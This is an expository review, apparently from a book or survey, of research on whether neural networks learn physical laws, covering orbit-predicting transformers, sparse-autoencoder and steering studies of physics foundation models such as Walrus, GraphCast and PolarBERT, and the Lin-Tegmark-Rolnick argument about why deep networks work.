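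The network often gave similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in very similar states. If it had learned the mechanics, it would have given nearly the same prediction for two orbits in nearly the same state, whatever invented quantity it was predicting.

The comparison with the oracle is not quite fair, because the state includes the planet's mass. In these simulations the planets do not attract one another and hardly move the star, so a planet's mass has almost no effect on its path. But Vafa and colleagues also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where both masses can be inferred from the motion, and the results were nearly identical.

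### Forces and formulas

Newton's law gives the force between a star and a planet as

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network to predict the force on the eight planets of our solar system, with the correct answer for 1% of the points on each orbit. The predictions for the other points were poor. An oracle that averaged the answers from the two labelled points with the most similar states did well.

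This failure is more surprising than it first appears, because the task had been simplified. The researchers had rescaled the forces so that the largest on each orbit had length 1, which removes the masses from the problem. The Earth's distance from the Sun varies by only about 3%, so the correct answer for the Earth is an arrow of nearly constant length pointing at the Sun. A network could produce that arrow without any knowledge of gravity if it had the planet's position in a usable form.

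Next, they fine-tuned the network to predict the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems and applied symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits the data. They did this for five samples of the predictions:

| Sample | Formula found, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45)/(1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
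| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |
| Newton's law | m₁m₂/r² |

The same search recovered Newton's law all five times when applied to the oracle's predictions. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample.

The formulas probably don't support that conclusion. According to the paper's appendix, the samples were random draws of 1,000 points from one test set, so there is no obvious reason for the network to treat them differently. More likely, its predictions followed no short formula, and the search found a different poor fit each time. The second formula doesn't contain the distance, and its value always lies between 0.54 and 1. The table is good evidence that the predictions broke the inverse-square law, but weak evidence of what the network computed instead.

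### Predicting an orbit without a force

The accurate forecasts and the bad forces are compatible, because an orbit can be continued by geometry alone. Suppose the star is at (0, 0) and we observe a planet three times, with positions in AU:

| Time in years | Position | Distance from the star |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 0) | 2 |
| 0.78 | (0, 3) | 3 |
| 1.36 | (−2, 3.46) | 4 |

Any ellipse with the star at one focus satisfies

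r = p − ux − vy

for some constants p, u and v. Three positions give three equations, and the solution is p = 3, u = 0.5 and v = 0. The orbit is therefore r = 3 − 0.5x, and its far end is at (−6, 0), 6 AU from the star.

We can calculate the arrival time without using a force or a mass, because Kepler's second law states that the line from star to planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. The line covered 7.42 square AU in the first 1.36 years, or 5.44 square AU per year. Half the ellipse has an area of 21.77 square AU, so the planet reaches the far end after 4.0 years.

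The simulator that generated the training data worked in a similar way. It solved Kepler's equation, which gives the position on a known ellipse at a given time. A network could therefore match the orbits in all 10 million solar systems without computing a force.

Knowing the force matters when something other than gravity changes the orbiting body's velocity. Suppose the body is a spacecraft orbiting a star with the mass of the Sun, and at the farthest point of its orbit the engine raises its speed from 1.81 to 2.57 AU per year. The spacecraft then follows a circle of radius 6 AU, but the ellipse fitted to its earlier positions predicts that it will return to within 2 AU of the star. The pull of gravity at that point is the same before and after the speed change, so a calculation that starts from the force and the new velocity gives the right path.

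### Changing the input and the training

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the force had not emerged, starting with the tokens. The network learns an embedding, a list of 768 numbers, for each bin. In the published 2025 network, they searched for the direction along which the embeddings best matched the true coordinate, and the best fit had an R² of about 0.86. For bins spread evenly over 100 AU, this means a typical error of nearly 11 AU, more than Saturn's distance from the Sun.

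The network's forecasts were far more accurate than that, so it must also have encoded positions in a form that a linear fit cannot recover. Such a rough map probably still explains much of the failure to predict the force arrows, because fine-tuning on a handful of labelled points per planet can succeed only if nearby bins have similar embeddings.

In small experiments with sine waves in place of orbits, the unexplained share of the variance followed

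1 − R² ≈ 0.52 V^1.33/D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens. Halving the number of bins reduces the unexplained share by a factor of 2.5, and doubling the data reduces it by a factor of 2.2. With 7,000 bins, however, the benefit of more data faded at large D. Fewer bins also make the forecasts coarser.

Liu and colleagues therefore dropped the tokens and gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that it worked less well. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to small errors that feed into the next prediction and grow, until the predicted planet falls into the star or flies away. They added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to predict well from imperfect histories. With the right amount of noise, the network beat the best token-based networks at every size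 of training set, but without noise it could lose to them when the training set was large.

Even then, the force was only partly readable from the activations. The last change was to the context length, the number of past positions available to the network, which they reduced from 100 to 2. For a short time step Δt, Newton's law gives

next = 2 × current − previous − GM(Δt)² × current/r³

where "next", "current" and "previous" are positions relative to the star and M is the star's mass. The last term is the acceleration due to gravity, multiplied by (Δt)². If GM is known, two positions are therefore enough to predict the third.

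### Ellipse or force?

To compare the two networks, Liu and colleagues trained linear probes on each network's activations. Some probes read out the size and components of the force, while others read out the ellipse's two half-axes and its Laplace-Runge-Lenz vector, which points from the star to the nearest point of the orbit. In the worked example, in units where GM = 1, the components of this vector are u and v.

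| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse | Long forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | More accurate |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | Less accurate |

The network that represents the force almost perfectly makes the worse forecasts. Liu and colleagues explain that fitting an ellipse to many positions is less sensitive to noise than calculating from the last two positions.

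The values near 0.9 are hard to interpret because the paper does not report a comparison to untrained networks. Bao (2026), in *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, found that when untrained networks received video of a pendulum, some function of their activations had a correlation of up to 0.91 with the pendulum's energy.

The task was also simpler than the original because every orbit had the same GM, so the force was a fixed function of the planet's position. In the 2025 data, the star's mass varied from 0.5 to 5 solar masses, so a network would need at least three positions to infer how strongly the star pulls.

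The probes alone do not show that either network uses these quantities. The network given only two past positions needs the acceleration or something equivalent, so it very likely does use the force. The spacecraft example above suggests testing the network given 100 positions by changing the velocity partway through an orbit. A network that fits one ellipse to the whole history should then make wrong predictions, while one that computes the force from recent positions should not. Liu and colleagues speculate that force-based networks would cope better with unfamiliar situations, but did not test this.

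### A limit of the network or of the training?

Vafa and colleagues say in their 2025 paper that models which predict sequences well often have little inductive bias towards the underlying laws. They also note that Lemos and co-workers had already recovered Newton's law of gravity from a different kind of network, which had Newton's laws of motion built in and was trained on orbital data. Some commentators read the 2025 result more broadly, as a verdict on AI in general. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* suggested that a failure to encode Newton's laws would be "a big setback to the AGI dream", the hope of building AI with general human-level abilities.

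One of their other experiments does suggest that the architecture matters. They trained several kinds of network on the moves of an agent walking along a row of five positions, then applied the probe. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.48 for treating different routes to the same position alike. An LSTM, which processes a sequence one step at a time while keeping a running summary, scored 0.78. Both networks had predicted only legal moves.

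Liu and colleagues show that transformers can represent the force when the training favours it. But they chose a context length of two because they knew the form of Newton's law, and nobody could choose so confidently if the law were unknown. The conference version of *From Kepler to Newton* says the key is a few simple assumptions, not more data or larger models. This claim is a little too strong, since more data did improve the map of positions in the paper's sine-wave experiments.

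*Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu's blog post on the thinking behind the 2026 paper, argues that there is more than one good model of the world. People can predict the flight of a ball without Newton's equations. If the only task is to predict planetary motion, ellipses and forces both work, so the data don't favor a network that learns forces. Liu suggests more varied training, including on chaotic motion, which no simple curve describes.

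That argument is convincing, but Liu also writes that the transformer had been learning Kepler's laws all along. The evidence for this comes from the redesigned network, with continuous coordinates and a single stellar mass, and nobody has shown that the 2025 network fits ellipses.

In a later study, *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the tokens and the long context. They trained transformers of about the same size on 100,000 orbits and tried several ways to build in physical structure. The networks in the table below all use positions relative to the star. Some have an added module that works with the distances and relative motions of the bodies, and some are also trained to predict how the representation of each body changes over time. For the last column, they trained a linear readout of the acceleration without changing the network. An error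 of 1 is no better than always answering zero.

| Network | Forecast error (AU²) | Error in reading out acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Relative positions | 0.203 | 0.987 |
| With the extra objective | 0.140 | 0.994 |
| With the added module | 0.063 | 0.988 |
| With both | 0.144 | 0.994 |

The added module cut the forecast error by more than two thirds, but the acceleration could still barely be read from the network. It may still have been encoded there. The orbits ranged from 0.3 to 32 AU in size, so typical accelerations differed by a factor of more than 10,000, and a single linear formula may fail over such a range. IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, also notes in its summary of earlier work on oscillators that a network can encode a quantity non-linearly.

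Christou and colleagues also repeated the force test with 25 labelled points per orbit, fine-tuning the whole network. They scored direction by the cosine of the angle between predicted and true force, which is 1 if every predicted force points at the star. The average was 0.34 for the plain network and 0.54 for the best variant, although each result comes from a single pretrained network. Teaching the force during the original training did not improve the forecasts. Their average error rose from 1.1 to 4.9 AU², with very large differences between runs.

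### Can a network have a law and not use it?

Vafa and colleagues judge a network by how it extrapolates after fine-tuning. Poor extrapolation could mean that the network hasn't learned the law, or that fine-tuning failed to make use of it. Their own experiment with language models shows that a model can fail to apply a law that it could certainly state. They gave three reasoning models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them. The models had to fill in the missing values without being told that the numbers were forces. A constant divided by r² would have given those values, and any one of the ten known forces determines the constant. Most of the answers were poor, although the models had been trained on a great deal of text about Newtonian physics.

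Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer on transcripts of the board game Othello, then measured how consistently it treated different sequences of moves that lead to the same board. It scored 0.70, no better than the 0.71 of a network without this training. But when they fine-tuned both networks to identify which colour had more pieces, the one trained on games was right 96% of the time and the other 75%. Despite its low score, the trained network had evidently learned something useful about the board. Further tests suggested that it tended to group together boards that allow the same next moves, which is all that predicting legal moves requires.

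Probes of activations have the opposite weakness. They can find quantities that the network never uses, as Vafa and colleagues point out in defence of their approach. Their criterion is more useful to a physicist who wants to apply a network to new problems, but it cannot show what the network contains.

Whether such a network understands orbits may not have a yes-or-no answer. Freeborn (2026) argues in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that understanding comes in degrees, and that deep networks often have a "fractured" form of it, made up of pieces that are each reliable only locally. On this account, a network that fits ellipses understands orbits to some degree, because an ellipse is a compact description that supports good predictions, although it covers fewer situations than Newton's law.

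Bao's pendulum study shows that a network can learn a physical law and still make predictions that violate it. Bao trained three copies of a video-prediction network called DreamerV3 on a frictionless pendulum, then searched their activations for a quantity that stays constant during each swing but differs between swings. The search did not use the energy, but the quantity it found had a correlation of about 0.97 with the energy in all three networks. For networks trained on a damped pendulum, which loses energy, the correlation was below 0.1.

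When the networks had to predict many frames ahead without new input, this quantity began to drift. Bao then adjusted the activations at every step to push it back towards its original value. This reduced the prediction error by about 3% in all three networks, whereas similar corrections based on random quantities typically increased it by about 54%. In one network, however, 3 of the 20 random corrections worked better than the one based on energy, and Bao could not explain why.

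## Large physics models: features found and features used

The difference between the features a network contains and the features it uses matters even more in the largest networks for physical data, which nobody can examine weight by weight. Researchers found features for several physical properties in a network trained on events from a neutrino detector. One of the network's outputs barely used these features, but a second output, computed from the same activations, depended on them.

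### One network for many tasks

A foundation model is a network that researchers train once on a broad collection of data, a stage called pretraining, and then adapt to particular tasks. In physics, the data may be events from a detector or simulations of many different systems.

Walrus, built by the research group Polymathic AI, belongs to the first kind. It is a transformer with 1.3 billion parameters, pretrained on 19 kinds of simulation, from sound waves and ordinary fluids to plasmas and astrophysics. Given several successive snapshots of a system, it predicts the next one. PolarBERT belongs to the second kind. It learned from simulated events in IceCube, a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice. Its main body turns each event into a representation, from which a small output network, called a head, computes an answer. Researchers can attach a new head for each task.

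Google DeepMind's GraphCast has a narrower purpose, forecasting the weather. But it has 36.7 million parameters and was trained on 40 years of global weather data, so it is just as hard to interpret.

A network that handles many physical systems with the same weights might save capacity by using one representation of rotation for all of them, or it might store separate patterns for each system. Text already contains human concepts, so it is not very surprising that language models represent them. Simulation data are only numbers on a grid, so there is less reason to expect a network trained on them to represent concepts that a physicist would recognise.

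### Rewriting activations as a few features

Single neurons are a poor place to look for such concepts, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate them. It takes the list of activations h from one layer and works in two steps:

1. The encoder computes a score for each of many features, usually several times as many as there are neurons. It keeps only a few scores and sets the rest to zero. The result is a list z.
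2. The decoder rebuilds the activations as ĥ = b + Σ zⱼfⱼ, where b is a fixed offset and fⱼ is the direction that belongs to feature j.

Training adjusts both parts to make the squared error |h − ĥ|² small. Some designs enforce sparsity by keeping only the k largest scores. Others add a penalty, so that the loss becomes

|h − ĥ|² + λ Σ |zⱼ|

where λ sets how much each active feature costs.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the autoencoder has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). For simplicity, suppose the encoder uses the same directions with no offsets and keeps only the largest score. The activations (3, 4) give scores of 3, 4 and 5, so the autoencoder keeps the third feature and rebuilds 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4) exactly. The activations (2, 0.1) give scores of 2, 0.1 and 1.28, so it keeps the first feature and rebuilds (2, 0), with a squared error of 0.01.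 The first neuron is active in both cases, but a different feature is active in each. The penalty also favors the third feature for (3, 4), since the first two features would need a total activation of 3 + 4 = 7 and the third needs only 5.

Nothing in this training refers to physics. A feature is a pattern that helps to rebuild the activations from a small number of patterns, and researchers have to check separately whether it corresponds to anything physical.

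### Steering a fluid simulation

When researchers already know which phenomenon they want, they can do without an autoencoder. Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025), in *Physics Steering*, looked for a single direction in Walrus's activations that controls vortices. They used shear flow, in which neighbouring layers of fluid slide past each other and may roll up:

1. They ran Walrus on 18 shear flows with vortices and 10 without, and recorded the activations of its last transformer block.
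2. They averaged the activations in each group and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is the vortex direction.
3. During new predictions, they added a multiple of this direction to the activations at every step, then rescaled the result to its original overall size.

Subtracting the direction turned a flow with two vortices into smooth, parallel layers. An edit that merely suppressed all change could have had the same effect, because Walrus predicts the change from one snapshot to the next and the flow starts out smooth. Fear and colleagues therefore added the direction to flows that would have stayed smooth, and at moderate strength well-formed vortices appeared. They found a direction for diffusion in a similar way. A third direction, derived from the same flows sampled at different frame rates, made vortices form earlier or later.

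The directions also worked on other systems, especially when averaged over positions. In a simulated gas with shock waves, the vortex direction produced more rotation, mostly along the shock fronts, where a physicist would expect it. The speed direction made the fronts advance faster. More surprisingly, the vortex direction turned moving spots into spirals in a chemical reaction with no flowing fluid. Fear and colleagues suggest that Walrus may have learned an abstract representation of rotation.

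The chemical result is weaker than it looks, because the same reaction forms spirals by itself at other settings, and many kinds of disturbance might trigger them. The paper reports no control that adds random directions of the same size, which would show whether the vortex direction is special. The researchers also judged the effects by eye. In some tests, subtracting the vortex direction inverted the pressure field, although less rotation should have flattened it. Flows far from forming vortices needed such strong edits that their velocity and pressure became unphysical.

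The edits change the simulations, but Fear and colleagues leave open whether Walrus simulates a valid disturbance, follows altered but consistent physics, or only makes the output look more like a vortex.

### Murky features in the same network

Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026), in *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics*, also studied Walrus on shear flow, but used a sparse autoencoder to find the features. They trained it on a middle block, where it turned the 2,816 activations at each position into 22,528 features, with 32 active at a time.

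Nobody can inspect that many features, so they ranked them by how closely each feature's total activation tracked enstrophy, the squared vorticity summed over the whole flow, during one reference simulation. The best feature had a rank correlation of 0.85. They set a threshold for chance by shuffling the enstrophy values in time 100 times and taking the 99th percentile of the resulting correlations, 0.30. About 10% of the features exceeded this threshold according to the text, or 6% according to a figure caption, so enstrophy hardly narrowed the search.

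The shuffling test was probably too lenient because shuffling destroys any steady drift over time. Enstrophy changes gradually during a simulation, and two quantities that both drift steadily will correlate strongly even if they have nothing else in common. Comparing the features with the enstrophy of a different simulation would be a stricter test.

At time step 15, ten leading features were active in corresponding places in two simulations whose viscosities differed by a factor of five, and one of them filled the same bands of fluid in both. The resemblance faded at later steps, and the same features showed hardly any spatial pattern in a third simulation. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald could not say whether this inconsistency came from Walrus itself or from their choice of layer, autoencoder and ranking.

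A known weakness of sparse autoencoders could partly explain the Walrus result. In *Mechanistic Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoder Neural Operators*, Tolooshams, Shen and Anandkumar (2025) moved a handwritten digit across an image and found that a standard sparse autoencoder kept switching to different features, although the digit stayed the same. Their own design, which records where each feature is active, kept using the same ones. This weakness can't fully explain the Walrus result because Rosenfeld and Sonnewald applied their autoencoder separately at each of 32 × 32 positions, which could in principle let the same features follow a moving vortex.

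The two Walrus studies are compatible. Any two groups of simulations have a difference between their average activations, and adding it can push the output towards one group even if no single feature in the network represents a vortex. The studies also examined different blocks.

### A hurricane feature in a weather model

Weather offers better checks than shear flow, because storms are catalogued and every realistic forecast obeys certain physical laws. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) used both checks on GraphCast in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*. GraphCast represents the globe as 40,962 points with 512 activations each, and updates these activations in 16 layers. Their autoencoder rewrote each point's activations after the eighth layer using at most 32 of 4,096 features.

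Many features followed the daily or yearly cycle. Two of them tracked the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, although GraphCast takes no sea ice data as input and does not predict sea ice. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that the model infers the extent of the ice from the weather, but they stress that they have shown only a correlation. Almost anything in the polar regions with a strong yearly cycle would correlate with sea ice.

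Another autoencoder, trained as a check on a GraphCast with random weights, also found features with daily and yearly cycles, so those cycles come from the data and are not evidence of learning. The most active features of the untrained network mostly marked particular regions of the globe, whereas those of the trained network looked more like weather patterns. Some features of the trained network followed the model's internal grid and were unrelated to the weather.

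The clearest physical feature responds to tropical cyclones. MacMillan and Ouellette tested each feature separately as a cyclone detector, using labelled maps from 2019 to 2021. The best one had an F1 score of 0.48, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cyclone points detected. The score is better than it sounds because there were about 10,000 points without a cyclone for every point with one. The best single neuron scored only 0.01, but single neurons are easy to beat, and a linear probe on all 512 activations would have been a fairer comparison.

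They then edited the feature during a forecast of Hurricane Ida in August 2021, multiplying its activation by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5 at each of 40 six-hour steps. They did not change the part of the activations that the autoencoder could not reconstruct, so only the feature's contribution varied. Larger factors gave stronger winds and lower pressure, and smaller factors gave a weaker storm. The storm kept roughly to its path and died down over land, except at the largest factor, where it grew without limit.

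An edit could make the winds stronger and still produce an impossible storm. Around the eye of a real hurricane, the pressure force nearly balances the centrifugal and Coriolis forces:

g ∂Z/∂r = v²/r + fv

Here Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r is the distance from the eye, v is the wind speed around it, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and f is a number that depends on latitude. If the wind 50 km from the eye rises from 40 to 50 metres per second, the slope of the pressure surface must increase by about 54%. When the edits were moderate, the winds in GraphCast's forecasts matched those calculated from its pressure fields.

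This is much stronger evidence than a picture that looks right. Weakening the feature also weakened the storm, which suggests that ordinary forecasts depend on the feature's normal value. It is less clear that the feature itself contains the balance of forces. MacMillan and Ouellette point out that the eight layers after the edit may correct an inconsistent change before it reaches the output.

### An atlas of neutrino events

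IceCube consists of light sensors on long strings in the ice. When a neutrino hits an atom, the collision creates particles that give off light, and physicists use the pattern of light pulses to work out where the neutrino came from. The detector marks some pulses as "auxiliary", mostly because no neighbouring sensor on the same string recorded light within a microsecond, and these pulses are more likely to be noise.

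PolarBERT receives up to 127 pulses per event and condenses them into a summary of 256 numbers. In pretraining, it learned to predict hidden sensors and the total charge, which measures how much light the detector recorded. Further training taught it to predict the neutrino's direction. The direction head receives only the 256 numbers, so no information can bypass an edit to them.

Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 1,024 features on these summaries. On average, 16 features were active per event. They chose its settings without looking at any physical labels, and then tested the features in three stages, with separate events for discovery, validation and intervention:

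1. **Association.** A feature had to separate two kinds of event, such as clean ones and ones full of auxiliary pulses. The measure was the AUROC, the chance that a random event of the right kind activates the feature more strongly than a random event of the other kind. Guessing gives 0.5.
2. **Selectivity.** The feature had to keep separating them when the researchers compared only events with similar pulse counts, charge and direction.
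3. **Causal relevance.** Removing the feature had to change a head's answer by more than removing other features that were active about as often.

Most of the 1,024 features matched no concept that the researchers tested. A few passed the first two stages:

| Feature | Active on | AUROC | Lowest AUROC among similar events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright-clean | Events with much light and few auxiliary pulses | 0.91 | 0.79 |
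| Second clean feature | Clean events | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Auxiliary | Events dominated by auxiliary pulses | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Depth | Light deep or high in the detector | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The researchers used the controls to name features as well as to select them. Clean events tend to be bright, so a feature for one property is easily mistaken for a feature for the other. Among clean events alone, the first feature still separated bright from dim events with an AUROC of 0.82, so the researchers named it after both properties. When they added artificial auxiliary pulses to events, the auxiliary feature's activation rose and the bright-clean feature's activation fell, as expected from their labels.

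The depth feature came from a second autoencoder, trained on the network's second layer. No feature of the final summary passed the tests for depth, and none distinguished long tracks of light from compact blobs, although linear probes could partly recover an event's shape from the summary. The features found in one layer are therefore an incomplete list of what the network represents.

### The same features, unused and used

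Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues then removed the features one at a time and in groups. Removing the bright-clean feature increased the direction head's average error by 0.034°, compared with 0.024° for unrelated features. For comparison, replacing the whole summary with its average changed the predicted direction by 56°. Removing all 194 features that weakened as the share of auxiliary pulses rose made no difference, and neither did copying the values of clean events into noisy ones.

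On its own, a null result like this is hard to interpret. Perhaps the same information remained elsewhere in the summary, or perhaps the edits removed nothing of importance. The researchers' next step helps to rule out the second possibility. They froze the network and trained a new head on the same 256 numbers to predict how wrong the direction head would be for each event. They then repeated the removals:

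| Features removed | Change in the direction head's error | Effect on the error predicted by the new head |
|---|---|---|
| Bright-clean | +0.03° | × 1.36 |
| Both clean features | +0.03° | × 1.38 |
| All 194 clean-side features | −0.02° | × 2.18 |
| All 135 auxiliary-side features | −0.01° | × 0.92 |

The factors apply to 1 plus the predicted error in degrees. Removing the bright-clean feature, for example, raises a predicted error of 10° to 14°. The directions of the changes also make sense, since an event should be harder to reconstruct if it seems less clean and easier if it seems less noisy.

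The edits therefore did remove information that another head needed. A physical quantity can be easy to decode from a representation even when a particular output makes almost no use of it. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues conclude that "represented but not used" describes a relation between a representation and one head, not a fixed property of the feature.

The information was there because total charge was one of the pretraining targets. A linear probe could recover charge almost perfectly before the network was trained to predict directions (R² = 0.997), but R² fell to 0.960 afterwards. The direction training did not reward preserving information about charge, and some of it was lost.

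It is less clear which features the direction head does use. One feature that the researchers had not validated had a large effect. Setting it to zero increased the error by 15.0° for bright clean events and 10.9° for dim ones. Its average activation rises with charge, but raising it above its natural value also worsened the results, so the head does not treat it as a measure of brightness. The researchers also calculated which directions in the summary affect the answer most. One direction accounted for 98% of the total sensitivity, but it matched no named quantity, and it accounted for none of the sensitivity for the typical event.

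The new head is useful for selecting events. The median error over all events is 51.3°, so most of the predicted directions are poor. Keeping only the 20% of events with the highest charge lowers the median to 20.2°, while keeping the 20% with the lowest predicted error lowers it to 3.2°. An ordinary linear regression on the summary does equally well, so the gain comes from the summary and doesn't require the autoencoder. Physicists already expected bright, clean events to be easier to reconstruct. The autoencoder showed that the information was available and that the new head relies on it.

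### Doubts about sparse autoencoders

Most criticism of sparse autoencoders comes from work on language models. The first problem is that the features depend on the autoencoder's random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in these weights. In one case, with about 131,000 features, only 30% were shared. They recommend treating the features as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a list of what the model uses.

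*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) qualifies this conclusion. The features that recur between runs carry most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The other features matter little individually, but together they cover groups of directions that do recur. Each run divides those groups up differently.

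*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 studies, raises two further doubts. Autoencoders trained on networks with random weights can score about as well on common measures of interpretability as those trained on trained networks. Simple methods are also competitive with autoencoders. In one benchmark, which tested steering a language model to answer in a chosen language, adding a difference between average activations, much as in the Walrus steering study, scored 84.5. The same method applied to autoencoder features scored 42.3, although the two versions edited different layers.

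The four physics studies guard against these problems to very different degrees:

| Doubt | Walrus, steering | Walrus, features | GraphCast | PolarBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features vary between runs | No autoencoder | No repeat runs reported | No repeat runs reported | Four runs |
| Untrained networks also score well | Not tested | Not tested | Compared by eye | Not tested |
| Simple methods may do as well | Simple method itself | Not tested | Single neurons only | Principal components and linear probes |
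| An edit may work for the wrong reason | Several systems, judged by eye | No edits | Checks of physical laws | Comparable features as controls |

The repeat runs on PolarBERT fit the findings of Gerasimov and colleagues. All four autoencoders had a bright-clean feature, which passed every control in three of them, while the auxiliary feature passed in only one. The larger groups of clean-side and auxiliary-side features appeared in all four. The central contrast held in all four runs for the bright-clean feature and in three for the group of 194. In the fourth, removing the corresponding group changed the direction head's output by about 10°, because the group included a feature that the autoencoder needed to rebuild the summary.

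The features did not consistently outperform simple methods. One principal component separated auxiliary events about as well as the auxiliary feature (0.85 against 0.84), but separated clean events less well than the bright-clean feature (0.85 against 0.91). A linear probe separated well-reconstructed events from badly reconstructed ones with an AUROC of 0.925, while no single feature passed the tests for this task. The lack of an untrained network for comparison matters less here than it would elsewhere, because the two heads would still differ in how they use charge and noise even if random weights also preserved that information.

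The autoencoder has a clearer advantage in a study of fluid flow. Hu, Glatt and Liu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization*, used a network that predicts the regular shedding of vortices behind a cylinder. Such predictions can have the right pattern but gradually fall out of step with the real flow. They tried to shift the oscillation by a third of a period by editing the network's activations. To do this, they looked for pairs of features that oscillate a quarter of a cycle apart, like a sine and a cosine, and rotated each pair. This removed 26.1% of the squared error with autoencoder features, 16.0% with principal components and 4.1% with the raw activations. They chose the settings on the same simulation they used for the test, so these figures may be too favourable.

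In the same experiment, multiplying features by a constant more than doubled the error, and fixing them at a constant value made it almost six times as large. Multiplication worked well for GraphCast's hurricane, presumably because the aim there was to change the storm's strength. A shift in timing requires coordinated changes to several features.

Editing a feature can change a network's output even if the network does not normally use that feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case in which the edited direction had one part that correlated with a concept but had no connection to the output, and another that could affect the output but was normally inactive. Editing them together changed the answer through a route that the network did not ordinarily use. The vortex direction in Walrus could work like this, because a difference between averages includes everything that differs between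 the two groups. The removals in PolarBERT are less prone to this problem because they only take away activity that was already present.

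## Two explanations from physics: simple laws and coarse-graining

The networks in the preceding sections have from a couple to 1.3 billion adjustable numbers, far fewer than the 10⁴⁸¹ configurations of a 40 × 40 magnet. Physicists have offered two reasons why so few are enough. One is that the laws behind the data are simple. The other is that a deep network works like the renormalization group, a method that describes a system at ever larger scales by averaging out small-scale detail.

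### Counting coefficients

Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2017), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, make the case for simple laws. They work with the logarithm of the probability, which for a magnet is −E/T plus a constant. Written as a weighted sum of products of spins, an arbitrary energy function for 1,600 spins has 2¹⁶⁰⁰ coefficients. Real energy functions have far fewer, for three reasons. They contain only products of a few variables (usually two to four, and four in the standard model of particle physics). They are local, so only nearby variables multiply each other. And they are symmetric, so the same coefficient recurs at every site. On a 40 × 40 lattice with periodic boundaries, the count falls as follows:

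| Assumption added | Coefficients left |
|---|---|
| None | More than 10⁴⁸¹ |
| At most two spins in a product | 1,280,801 |
| Only neighbours interact | 4,801 |
| Every site and both directions are alike | 3 |
| Up and down are alike | 2 |

One of the last two parameters is an offset that makes the probabilities add up to 1, so only the Ising model's single coupling remains. By similar reasoning, Lin and colleagues count 32 parameters for the whole standard model.

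Simple probabilities also make classification simple, because Bayes' theorem gives the probability of each class from the classes' energy functions, and a standard output layer can do this calculation. For example, Arnold and Schäfer showed that the best classifier for distinguishing two temperatures in the Ising model is a sigmoid of the energy plus a constant, so a network that can compute the energy needs only one more neuron to classify.

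### Multiplying with four neurons

The energy consists of products, but a neuron only adds up weighted inputs and applies a fixed function σ to the sum. Lin and colleagues show that four neurons can multiply two numbers u and v as accurately as we like. Near zero, any smooth σ is approximately

σ(x) ≈ σ(0) + σ′x + σ″x²/2

where σ′ and σ″ are its first two derivatives at zero. Feed the four neurons u + v, −u − v, u − v and −u + v. Add the first two outputs and subtract the other two. The constants cancel, and so do the terms in x. The squares leave

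σ″[(u + v)² − (u − v)²] = 4σ″uv

so dividing by 4σ″ gives the product. If σ″ happens to be zero at the origin, as it is for the sigmoid, a bias can shift the neurons to a point where it is not.

For example, σ(x) = ln(1 + eˣ) is a smooth version of the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Its second derivative at zero is 1/4, so the divisor is 1. To multiply 2 by 3, we first divide both numbers by 10. The neurons then receive 0.5, −0.5, −0.1 and 0.1, and their outputs are 0.9741, 0.4741, 0.6444 and 0.7444. The sum of the first two outputs minus the sum of the other two is 0.0594. Because we divided both numbers by 10, we multiply this result by 100, which gives 5.94.

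| Inputs shrunk by | Result for 2 × 3 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.39 |
| 10 | 5.94 |
| 100 | 5.999 |

A network can compute any polynomial with roughly four neurons per multiplication. More accuracy requires larger weights but no extra neurons. This result is stronger than the universal approximation theorem, which allows the number of neurons to grow without limit as the error shrinks.

However, with a factor of 100, the last layer multiplies a difference of 0.0006 by 10,000, along with any small error in the neurons. Lin and colleagues concede that gradient descent cannot reach arbitrarily large weights, though a factor of 10 already works reasonably well. The argument also needs a smooth σ. If σ replaces negative numbers with zero, the output of a network of fixed size is made of a limited number of flat pieces and cannot follow a curved surface exactly.

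### What depth saves

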